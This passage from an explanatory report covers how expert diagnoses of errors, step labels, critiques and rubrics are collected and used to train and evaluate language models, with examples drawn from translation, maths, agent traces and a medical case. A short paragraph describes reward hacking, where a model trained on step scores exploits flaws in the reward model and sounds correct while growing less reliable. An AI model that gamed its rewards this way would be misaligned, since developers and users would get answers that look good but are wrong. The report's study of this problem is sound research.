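| German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, best machine by error marking | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese, human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese, best machine by error marking | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

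Error marking ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The German paraphrase, whose writers had deliberately moved away from the obvious wording, rose from tenth place to third. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. For Chinese to English, the ranking from error marks correlated negatively with WMT's, though WMT's raters had compared each translation with a human one instead of with the Chinese original.

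The table suggests that these results came mostly from the raters' expertise rather than the error marking. Professionals who simply gave a number from 0 to 6 produced almost the same ranking as professionals who marked errors. Marking errors mainly added detail. The best German human translation had 0.75 error points per segment and the best machine translation had 2.02, and most major errors were mistranslations. The two professional methods agreed only moderately on individual segments, and we can't tell from the study which was right there because it uses the error marks as its standard.

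The ranking itself no longer holds. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs in the 2025 evaluation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found machines ahead of the human translation on accuracy, but criticises error-marking schemes for concentrating so heavily on accuracy. A translation with no errors can still be dull, which Kocmi and colleagues offer as one possible reason why fiction, surprisingly, got their highest scores.

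### What the evaluations use now

WMT has since simplified the diagnosis. In 2025 it kept MQM for two language pairs and used Error Span Annotation for the rest. In Error Span Annotation, raters mark each error as minor or major without categorizing it, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. WMT's standard for 2026 is a contrastive version, in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side (WMT, 2026).

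Dropping the categories loses little if raters can't agree on them. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared professionals who had marked the same translations for the 2023 evaluation. They measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two raters' marks match completely and 0 when none do. F1 was 0.51 when any overlap between two marks counted as a match. When the severity also had to match, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. When the category had to match, it was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.19 for awkward style. Even in detection, which sounds like the easiest task, raters rarely agreed on which segments had no errors (F1 was 0.10). That figure is low partly because such segments were rare, and many segments were long enough that a strict rater could nearly always find some small flaw.

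Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the side-by-side version with professional translators on 97 segments from English to Japanese. When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the time per translated segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may come from marking less. The lower error count hardly matters when the goal is to rank systems, but it could be a real loss for a developer who wants the errors themselves.

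### Where is an omission?

Highlighting works badly for omissions. Two pharmacists could agree completely about what answer A leaves out and still mark different lines, one choosing the dose and the other "Your doctor can advise you if you're unsure". A program that compares their highlights would count this as a disagreement.

Translation raters can mark omissions in two ways. Some MQM interfaces let them highlight the passage in the original that the translator left out, and in the 2026 WMT data they can place a zero-width mark where text is missing. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that 12.7% of all marks are zero-width. When professionals can compare a translation with the original, omissions are no harder for them than other errors. In Almaghout and colleagues' figures, F1 between professionals was 0.36 for omissions, practically the same as for mistranslations.

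The pharmacist has no original to compare with answer A, so they have to identify the omission by remembering what a good answer would contain. The closest place to mark the omission is in the prompt, where the user names the two medicines, so it would make sense to let raters highlight the prompt too.

Models seem especially weak at detecting omissions. Almaghout and colleagues tested four language models on the same translations. On mistranslations, all four came close to the professionals, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.37. On omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.30, but the other three scored between 0.06 and 0.15, even though they had the original text. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026.

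### The first wrong step

A mathematical solution comes in steps, so a rater can mark each step instead of highlighting words. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset began the large-scale use of this method in 2023. It contains about 800,000 human labels that mark steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

The integer-pairs problem described earlier shows why checking only the final answer isn't enough to find errors. The equation 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0 factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*) = 0, so every solution lies on one of two lines. With *x* and *y* between −100 and 100, the line 3*x* + 2*y* = 0 has 67 integer pairs and the line 4*x* − 3*y* = 0 has 51. Both contain (0, 0), so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. If a model miscounts 67 as 66 and doesn't subtract the shared point, the two mistakes cancel out. It gets 66 + 51 = 117, and a program that checks only the final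 number gives it full marks.

Wrong steps are common even in solutions that reach the right answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) split 1,000 solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B, into steps and judged each step separately. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right final answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong one. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) used a different measure and gave very low marks for reasoning to 66 of 996 correct answers.

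Raters usually look only for the first wrong step, which in the example is the count of 66. The addition that follows is much harder to mark, because the sum and the result are both correct but the reasoning doesn't account for the shared point. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) makes the general point that the first wrong step is easy to establish, but that there is no clear definition of a correct step after it. ProcessBench, a test of whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, avoids this difficulty. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), each solution is labelled with either the position of its first wrong step or a note that it has none.

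Stopping at the first mistake leaves everything after it unmarked. This is reasonable for a proof, where one false step can invalidate the rest. It would be a poor rule for a long medical report, because a wrong date on page one has no bearing on whether the dose on page six is safe.

### Failures in agents' traces

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, and its trace is the log of everything it did. Suppose an agent orders medicines for the patient in the ibuprofen example. At step 3 it opens last year's medication list, which is empty. At step 6 it runs an interaction checker, which correctly reports no problem with ibuprofen alone. At step 9 it orders the ibuprofen. A pharmacist would spot the error at step 9, but the cause is at step 3. Finding it requires reading the log and knowing that a newer list existed, which may take a pharmacist and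 a programmer working together.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to identify what causes failures in systems where several agents work together. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. In the example, the decisive mistake is opening the old list.

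Taken literally, this definition is too broad. It assumes that correcting a mistake makes all the later actions correct too, so fixing the very first mistake always leads to success, even if that mistake was a harmless typo. The annotators therefore had to judge which mistakes mattered, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective.

Three experts on AI agents annotated 184 failures for the Who&When dataset. For each failure, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained the mistake. The work took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, partly because they sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether the information was there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed. Models did much worse than the experts. The best method for finding the agent was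 right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

For a similar dataset, *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to find every error instead of one decisive error. Four annotators with experience in software engineering found 841 errors in 148 traces. For each error, they recorded the step, a category, the evidence, a description and the impact, from low to high. A trace took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate, and four rounds of checking brought the total per trace to nearly two hours.

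A simple count of errors would give a misleading picture of an agent's weaknesses because errors differ in severity. About 42% of the errors were faulty formatting or failures to follow instructions, and many of these had little impact. Failures of outside software were rare but could be catastrophic.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because reviewers changed only 5.3% to 5.6% of the steps they checked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the reviewers saw the existing marks, and accepting a mark is easier than finding the same error independently. Most steps in the dataset also contain no error, so leaving them unchanged would often be correct.

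*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, from 150 traces with expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The 14 types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the result. Agreement may be higher than in Who&When because naming a type of failure doesn't require annotators to pick out the same step among dozens.

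*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model then applied the types to all 1,642 traces. This avoids two hours of expert work per trace, but the model's labels need checking. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses its own list of failures, found that models given whole traces could sometimes recognise the broad type of failure but had trouble linking it to a particular turn or deciding whether a later message had repaired it.

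### Diagnosing with a model's help

A model can suggest errors for the expert to accept, correct or delete. Most experiments with professionals have been in translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised earlier error marks, some made by people and some by automatic systems. According to a summary of such studies by Almaghout and colleagues, revising automatic marks uncovered missed errors and took up to 12% less time than starting from scratch. In a 2025 experiment by Zouhar and others, raters with a model's suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without them, and their marks were more consistent with one another.

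There were three times as many marks, but some may not be real errors, because a rater who accepts a false suggestion adds to the count just like one who finds a real mistake. The better consistency is also hard to interpret, since two people who see the same suggestions will tend to agree even when the suggestions are wrong. A fairer test would plant known errors in the text and count how many raters find and how many correct passages they mark by mistake.

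False alarms could waste experts' time and add wrong diagnoses to the training data, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 medical answers contain a dangerous omission, and a pharmacist working alone finds six. A model flags 36 answers, including those six and three more real cases, so 27 of its flags are false. At two minutes per flag, the pharmacist spends 72 minutes to find three more errors, or 24 minutes for each. If the pharmacist also accepts one in nine of the false alarms, three wrong diagnoses enter the training data, as many as the real ones gained. A model trained on them may warn people about drugs that are safe for them. Using the flags is probably still worthwhile for catching errors that could cause kidney injuries, but it isn't for catching clumsy phrasing.

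Missed errors may be the bigger danger. The experiment by Zouhar and others also cut annotation costs by 24% by filtering out segments that appeared to have no errors. Experts who never see those segments can't catch any errors the filter missed. Answer A contains no false sentences and reads well, so a model that is weak at finding omissions could easily mark it as error-free.

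## From diagnosis to training: corrections, critiques and step-level rewards

A diagnosis affects a model only after a developer turns it into a training signal. The pharmacist noted that answer A recommends ibuprofen to somebody on lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide. A developer can turn that note into a corrected answer for the model to imitate, a pair of the faulty and corrected answers, a reward for particular sentences, or a critique given to the model during training.

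### Four uses of one note

To make a correction, the pharmacist or an editor rewrites answer A:

> I'm sorry your back is hurting! I advise against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, because the three together can damage your kidneys. Your pharmacist can tell you whether paracetamol would suit you. Gentle walking and a warm compress can also help.

The developer adds the prompt and this text to the instruction fine-tuning data. The model is not trained on answer A, so it learns what to write but not what to avoid.

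A preference pair keeps both the original and the corrected version, and the model is trained to prefer the correction using the preference loss described earlier. This comparison is cleaner than A against B, because A and B also differ in tone and layout. The less the editor changes besides the warning, the fewer other differences could explain the preference.

For a sentence-level reward, the pharmacist marks the dosing lines as harmful and leaves the advice about walking unmarked. The developer then trains a reward model on a few thousand marked answers to predict the marks. During reinforcement learning, that model scores each sentence of every new answer.

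To use the critique itself, the developer gives the model the prompt, answer A and the pharmacist's note, and has it write a second answer. The developer then trains the model to produce the second answer from the prompt alone, since users don't send a pharmacist's note with their questions. A model can also learn to write such notes.

### What a wrong seventh step teaches

These signals differ in how precisely they locate the mistake. Researchers call the task of locating it the credit assignment problem. Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps and, in the seventh, calculates 6 × 17 as 112 instead of 102. The final answer is wrong, so a program gives the solution a reward of 0.

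Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several solutions to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's own. If four of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.5 and the faulty solution gets −0.5. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO applies that number to every token (a word or part of a word), so training makes the six correct steps less likely along with the wrong one. Correct steps also appear in successful solutions, so this evens out, but only over many samples. If all eight solutions fail, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

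| Signal | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | −0.5 on every token | −0.5 on every token | −0.5 on every token |
| Step labels | Correct | Wrong | No label |
| Written critique | About 0 | −2.3 for "112", +2.1 for "102" | Depends on how the model rereads them |

If each step in a ten-step solution can be right or wrong, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Marking the whole solution wrong rules out only the combination in which every step is right. Learning that the first error is at step 7 leaves only eight combinations. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that both signals reveal that there is a mistake, but only the step label gives its location.

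A critique can also give the correct version of the step. In Hübotter and colleagues' method, self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. The training program shows it the problem and the feedback, then recalculates the probability the model gives each token of its original solution. A token's credit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose the model gave "112" a probability of 0.6 and "102" a probability of 0.1, and with the feedback "6 × 17 is 102" it gives them 0.06 and 0.8. The credit is ln 0.1 = −2.3 for "112" and ln 8 = 2.1 for "102". Tokens in the first six steps hardly change in probability, so their credit is close to zero.

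*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses a critique to decide where to cut the solution. The critique quotes each wrong sentence and gives a fix. The model then rewrites the solution from the last error onwards, and training covers only the rewritten part, which here would be steps 7 to 10. The critique also ends with the reference answer, so the method requires one.

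### Rewards for sentences and steps

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this idea with crowd workers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The workers marked three kinds of error in a small model's answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. The first gave +1 or −1 after every clause, the second gave +1 or −1 after every sentence, and the third scored the whole answer. They then trained the language model on the sum of the three rewards, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

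In a test on 200 questions, raters preferred the resulting model's answer 30.5% of the time and the answer of a model trained on ordinary comparisons 24.5% of the time, a modest gain. The rest were ties. The experiment also showed that each reward limited the side effects of the others. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied long stretches of its source material. Without the reward for facts, the model answered directly but made things up.

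Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for individual steps rather than sentences. The labels, called PRM800K, cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score drops to 0.06. They used the scores only to pick the best of many solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. On recent science and mathematics exams, the chosen solution was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when a reward model trained on final answers made the choice.

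For reinforcement learning, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct, which is −0.05 for a probability of 0.95 and −2.3 for 0.1. These rewards add up to the logarithm of Lightman and colleagues' score, so they rank solutions the same way, but most of the penalty falls on the bad step.

Programs have since taken over much of the labelling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the known answer. In the example, six of eight attempts might succeed from step 6 and only one of eight from step 7. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that this measures what happens after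 a step rather than whether the step is correct. An error that the model usually notices and repairs would still get a high score.

Jia and colleagues instead train a reward model on final answers alone, assuming that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is. Their model finds first errors better than earlier methods that used only final answers, but they say it still lags behind reward models trained on human step labels. The assumption also fails in the integer-pairs problem, where two mistakes cancelled out and produced the correct total of 117.

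*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on three sources of labels. The model trained on human labels was best at finding the first error, even though its dataset was the smallest. Labels from a model acting as judge came second, and labels from finished attempts came third. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions. That task mostly requires predicting whether a solution's final answer is right, which is what labels from finished attempts estimate.

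Step-level rewards are also open to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A medical model might learn to put "check with your doctor" after every dose, roughly as answer A already does, because that sentence tends to score well.

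### Learning from written critiques

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) introduced a procedure that later work built on. A model writes several revisions of its answer based on written feedback, a scoring function picks the revision that best follows the feedback, and the model trains on that revision. Only large models could use feedback. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. A follow-up on summaries, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), found that written feedback and comparisons together worked better than either alone.

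This procedure discards the critique after the revision is written. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some later methods keep it in the training data so that the model learns how a critique leads to a correction. The model may also learn to follow wrong critiques.

NVIDIA collected human-written critiques on a much larger scale. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the comparisons described earlier, over 7,000 people, again including specialists for science and code, wrote critiques two to ten sentences long. Other people then edited the answers to follow the critiques. The team trained one model to write critiques and another to apply them.

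After learning from corrected answers alone, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, probably because human editors had kept most of the original words and copying was an easy way to predict what they wrote. The team then built pairs that ranked a good edit above either no edit or an edit that ignored the critique, and trained on them with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The copying stopped once the model had learned from unchanged answers marked as failures as well as from examples of good edits.

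On Arena Hard, the benchmark judged by a language model, critique and editing raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model, Nemotron 70B, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, with a margin of error of about 1.5 on each score. When Nemotron criticised and edited its own answers, it scored 84.6. An editing model trained without critiques scored 84.5, while the comparable version with critiques scored 86.4. On an easier benchmark the version without critiques did better, so critiques seem to help mainly on hard prompts. The team also had people compare the original answers with those from a version that generated many drafts and critiques. On 44 prompts, they preferred that version's answer 16 times and the original 7 times.

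All of this happens while the user waits, so Wang and colleagues also trained models to give the improved answers straight away. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but this overstates the value of the critiques, because Nemotron wrote the first drafts and already scored 85.0 by itself. Nemotron's own rise to 88.4 is a fairer measure, though it also includes the benefit of picking the best of several drafts.

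In most of the newer work, models or programs write the critiques. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-235B to criticise answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model answers, reads the critique and answers again, and training then makes it more likely to give good second answers on its first try. Each second answer's reward is measured against the average reward of the first answers. If one of four first answers is right, the average is 0.25, and a correct revision gets +0.75. If all four revisions are right, comparing them with one another instead would give each of them 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

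Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critique.

| Task | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Letting the model revise its answers using critiques during ordinary GRPO training didn't improve its first answers on the puzzles (35.2%). The model learned to use critiques, which doesn't help users who don't supply them. Replacing the critique with only "correct" or "incorrect" also generally gave worse results. However, the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may be knowledge transferred from a stronger model.

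Hübotter and colleagues avoid that problem because their main feedback is a program's error messages and failed tests. On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. In a shorter run, the model reached 42.6% when its teacher copy was given only the model's own correct solution, and 48.3% when it was also given the program's output. Self-distillation still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the credit over all tokens, so both the content of the feedback and its precise placement helped. But the small Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO. As with GPT-3 in 2022, the model has to be able to interpret the feedback to benefit from it.

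Richer feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used the same kind of self-distillation on a code-writing benchmark and got 26.3% with feedback from a program and 30.4% without it. The reward was already detailed, so the feedback may have had little to add. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from this kind of training and argues that the model should also learn to predict the feedback, as Song and colleagues' best puzzle-solver did.

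### Is it worth paying an expert?

The main objection to expert diagnosis is that each diagnosis costs too much, while models can now write critiques for almost nothing. There is decent evidence for this. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the researchers labelled the steps in 50 records of a model searching for answers, and their labels agreed with those of another model, QwQ-32B, 84% of the time. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) notes that specially trained step-level reward models do worse than ordinary prompted models outside their training data, and it uses a general-purpose model to score steps without collecting any step labels. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), step-by-step critiques helped a 7-billion-parameter model solve 55% of the questions it had failed on all four attempts, compared with 7% when it was told only that its solution was incorrect.

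However, only 60% of those step-by-step critiques were valid. This is tolerable in mathematics because a program can check whether the revision reaches the right answer and discard it if it doesn't. No similar check exists for critiques of the ibuprofen answer. If a model critic misses the omission in answer A, as models often miss omissions in translations, training will reinforce the omission. The case for replacing experts is therefore much stronger in mathematics and code than in medicine.

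Diagnosis may also take less time than the objection assumes. In Wu and colleagues' study, marking errors took about six minutes per question, as did comparing answers, while writing a full answer took about fifteen. The times for marking and comparing aren't directly comparable, since workers marked one answer but compared four. Still, the marks seem to have been easier to learn from. The reward model for missing information predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, whereas the one trained on overall preferences predicted which answer workers preferred only 57.2% of the time.

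Developers can also reduce the number of expert judgements they need by training a reward model on written diagnoses. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. A reward model trained on the expert's written assessments, and updated with new ones as the small model changed, produced the same improvement with a third as many judgements. It produced about 80% of that improvement with up to twenty times fewer. The critiques worked equally well with or without scores. When the reward model learned from scores alone, the small model began to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update.

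The run that used the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 steps. At six minutes per critique, the first batch would take a human expert 300 hours, which is expensive but feasible. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. A language model also probably gives more consistent feedback than a group of pharmacists would.

### From single notes to prompts, criteria and tests

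Diagnoses are more useful when a developer collects them. Suppose pharmacists diagnose 500 answers and find that in 60 the model ignored a medicine the user had mentioned. The developer can write new prompts about other drug combinations. It can also add prompts from people who take no other medicines, so that the model doesn't learn to warn everybody.

Diagnoses can also help developers choose which answers experts see next. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with a model as the labeller, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Without an answer key, a developer of medical AI would have to look for answers that resemble past failures instead.

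Reviewers' repeated comments can become criteria. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) have a language model read reviewers' comments on many documents and draft a list of criteria, including when each applies and what to point out. The model then uses the list to predict the reviewers' comments on particular passages. When a prediction is wrong, it rewrites the criterion responsible or adds a new one. On nine tasks, another model scored the predictions at 2.9 out of 10 without criteria, 4.7 with the first draft and 4.9 after revision. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the first draft. Only two of the tasks, essays and research proposals, used real reviewers' comments. The improvement was clear for essays (from 8.0 to 8.7) but small enough to be noise for research proposals (from 3.0 to 3.4).

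A model can do some of this collecting itself. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), the model diagnoses its own failures and saves the lessons in a lasting "playbook". It can only learn from failures that show up in the feedback, and a user who follows answer A may never report back.

Finally, the developer can keep some of the 60 cases out of training and use them to test whether the model has learned to check users' medicines or has only memorised the warnings. It is best to hold out whole drug combinations, because a question about ibuprofen and lisinopril tests very little if the model has trained on the same question in other words.

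## Rubric design: writing down what a good answer needs

A rubric sets out in advance what a good answer to a prompt should contain, whereas a diagnosis describes what went wrong in an existing answer. It consists of weighted criteria, which are statements that a grader can mark as met or not met, such as "warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of someone on these two medicines".

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows three types of rubric from educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric grades several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions. Most of the rubrics below are atomic, because "does the answer name the kidney risk?" leaves less room for opinion than "how safe is the answer, from 1 to 5?"

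### Checklists, principles and reference answers

A general checklist applies the same criteria to every prompt, such as whether the answer is correct, clear and complete. A crowd rater using one would probably pass answer A, the friendly one that gives the usual ibuprofen dose. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared general and specific criteria on medical questions. Model graders picked a physician's answer over a bad one more often with criteria written for that question than with criteria shared between questions. The shared criteria often fitted both answers and produced ties. The test somewhat favours specific criteria, though, because Dhole and Agichtein made the bad answers by having a model follow criteria meant for unrelated questions.

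Principles such as "put the user's safety first" are broader still. They cover prompts nobody foresaw, but a grader can apply this one to answer A only if they already know about the drug interaction.

A reference answer is a single good answer to compare others with. The pharmacist's corrected version of answer A could serve as one. It includes a warning about the kidneys and a tip about warm compresses. A grader who has only this text must work out that omitting the warning is serious and omitting the tip isn't, whereas a rubric makes that explicit.

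### How an expert writes a rubric

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions, with 10 to 30 criteria per rubric. The *PRBench* rules also work for the ibuprofen prompt.

The pharmacist starts by listing what a good answer needs. A first draft might read "warns about the kidneys and says to ask a pharmacist", "suggests something safer" and "isn't dangerous".

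The criterion "Warns about the kidneys and says to ask a pharmacist" combines two requirements, so a grader has no correct verdict for an answer that meets only one. The pharmacist splits it into two criteria. Only someone who already knows the danger can apply the criterion "Isn't dangerous". Akyürek and colleagues require criteria to be self-contained, meaning that they include all the information a grader needs. The pharmacist therefore specifies that an answer is dangerous if it gives a dose without mentioning the interaction.

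That criterion becomes a penalty, with a negative weight. To set weights, the PRBench writers first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number from −10 to +10 within that level's range. Choosing the level first is meant to make the numbers more consistent. The pharmacist's rubric now looks like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Level | Answer A | Answer B |
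|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the kidney risk of taking ibuprofen with the user's two medicines | +10 | Critically important | Not met | Met |
| Says to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any | +5 | Important | Not met | Met |
| Names a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +3 | Slightly important | Not met | Not met |
| Gives a dose without mentioning the interaction | −8 | Critically detrimental | Applies | Doesn't apply |

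Answer A and an answer that says only "ask your pharmacist" both fail to mention the kidneys, but the second sends the user somewhere safe, while answer A tells the user to take the tablets. The penalty separates the two, so it doesn't just punish answer A twice for the same omission. It has to stay a single criterion, because "gives a dose" by itself would penalise an answer that explains the danger and then mentions the dose a doctor might allow.

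The pharmacist then tries the rubric on real answers. Suppose one says that taking ibuprofen for years can damage the kidneys. It would earn ten points under a criterion that said only "names the kidney risk", although the user would never learn that their own medicines matter. The wording in the table therefore mentions the two medicines. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and professional tasks, did something similar on a larger scale, checking low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightening those that were too easy.

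Finally, another expert reviews the rubric. In PRBench, a second expert edited each task, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But agreement with the written criteria doesn't show whether any are missing. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two people wrote each rubric independently and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the consensus criteria. This removes personal quirks, but it could also remove the most valuable criterion. If only one of two pharmacists remembers the drug interaction, a strict reviewer might delete that criterion, which is worth +10 points.

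This work is expensive. *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts work in turn on each of 872 items, at a cost of $44 to $74 per expert per item. The total, including a reference answer for each item, was about $154,000, or $177 per item.

### Criteria that only an expert can check

A crowd rater applying the criterion "Names a safer painkiller" might accept naproxen, which belongs to the same group of drugs as ibuprofen and carries the same risk. The pharmacist could list the acceptable painkillers, but raters would then fail a good suggestion that isn't on the list. Or the pharmacist could keep the loose wording and pay experts to grade. Listing is probably better here because there are few candidates and the criterion is worth only three points.

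Many finance questions have more than one right answer, because analysts can define the same ratio in different ways. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) records the correct value under each accepted definition. An answer passes if it uses one definition consistently and matches the value for that definition. Where several conclusions are defensible, *FinAutoRubric* gives some of the points for the conclusion and the rest for the evidence and reasoning behind it. An untrained grader can check whether an answer cites evidence, but judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion is much harder, and experts can't put everything they know about that into words.

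The writer also has to decide whether to read models' answers before writing the rubric. Zhang and colleagues didn't allow this, because writers who have seen two answers may choose criteria that fit their favourite. But a pharmacist who hasn't seen answer A may not think of penalising a dose without a warning. Writing the positive criteria first and adding penalties after reading some answers seems a reasonable compromise.

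### The case for human rubrics

Developers could avoid most of this cost if models could write good rubrics. The best evidence that they can't comes from RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers in which the better answer is known. Zhang and colleagues had models pick the better answer with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with one written by humans.

| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
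|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Two of these graders did worse than a coin toss without a rubric because the pairs were chosen to be hard. Zhang and colleagues took them from existing preference data and kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions: the prompt had several requirements, the worse answer looked better, or the reasoning contained errors that the final answer could hide. An answer counted as looking better if it was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Answers A and B would have met at least one of the three conditions.

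Even the best method for writing rubrics with a model recovered only 54% of the human criteria. One user asked for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required acknowledging this. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, and the grader chose an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

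The gap was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer in 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics, depending on the method, and in 89% to 91% with human ones. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. With human rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% using only two criteria picked at random, so the human advantage lies in choosing the right criteria.

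### The case for machine rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model rather than to choose between answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a test set for which physicians wrote the criteria. A model grader supplied the rewards, and the researchers measured the result on another 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

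| What the grader used to set the reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| A plain scale from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same scale, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

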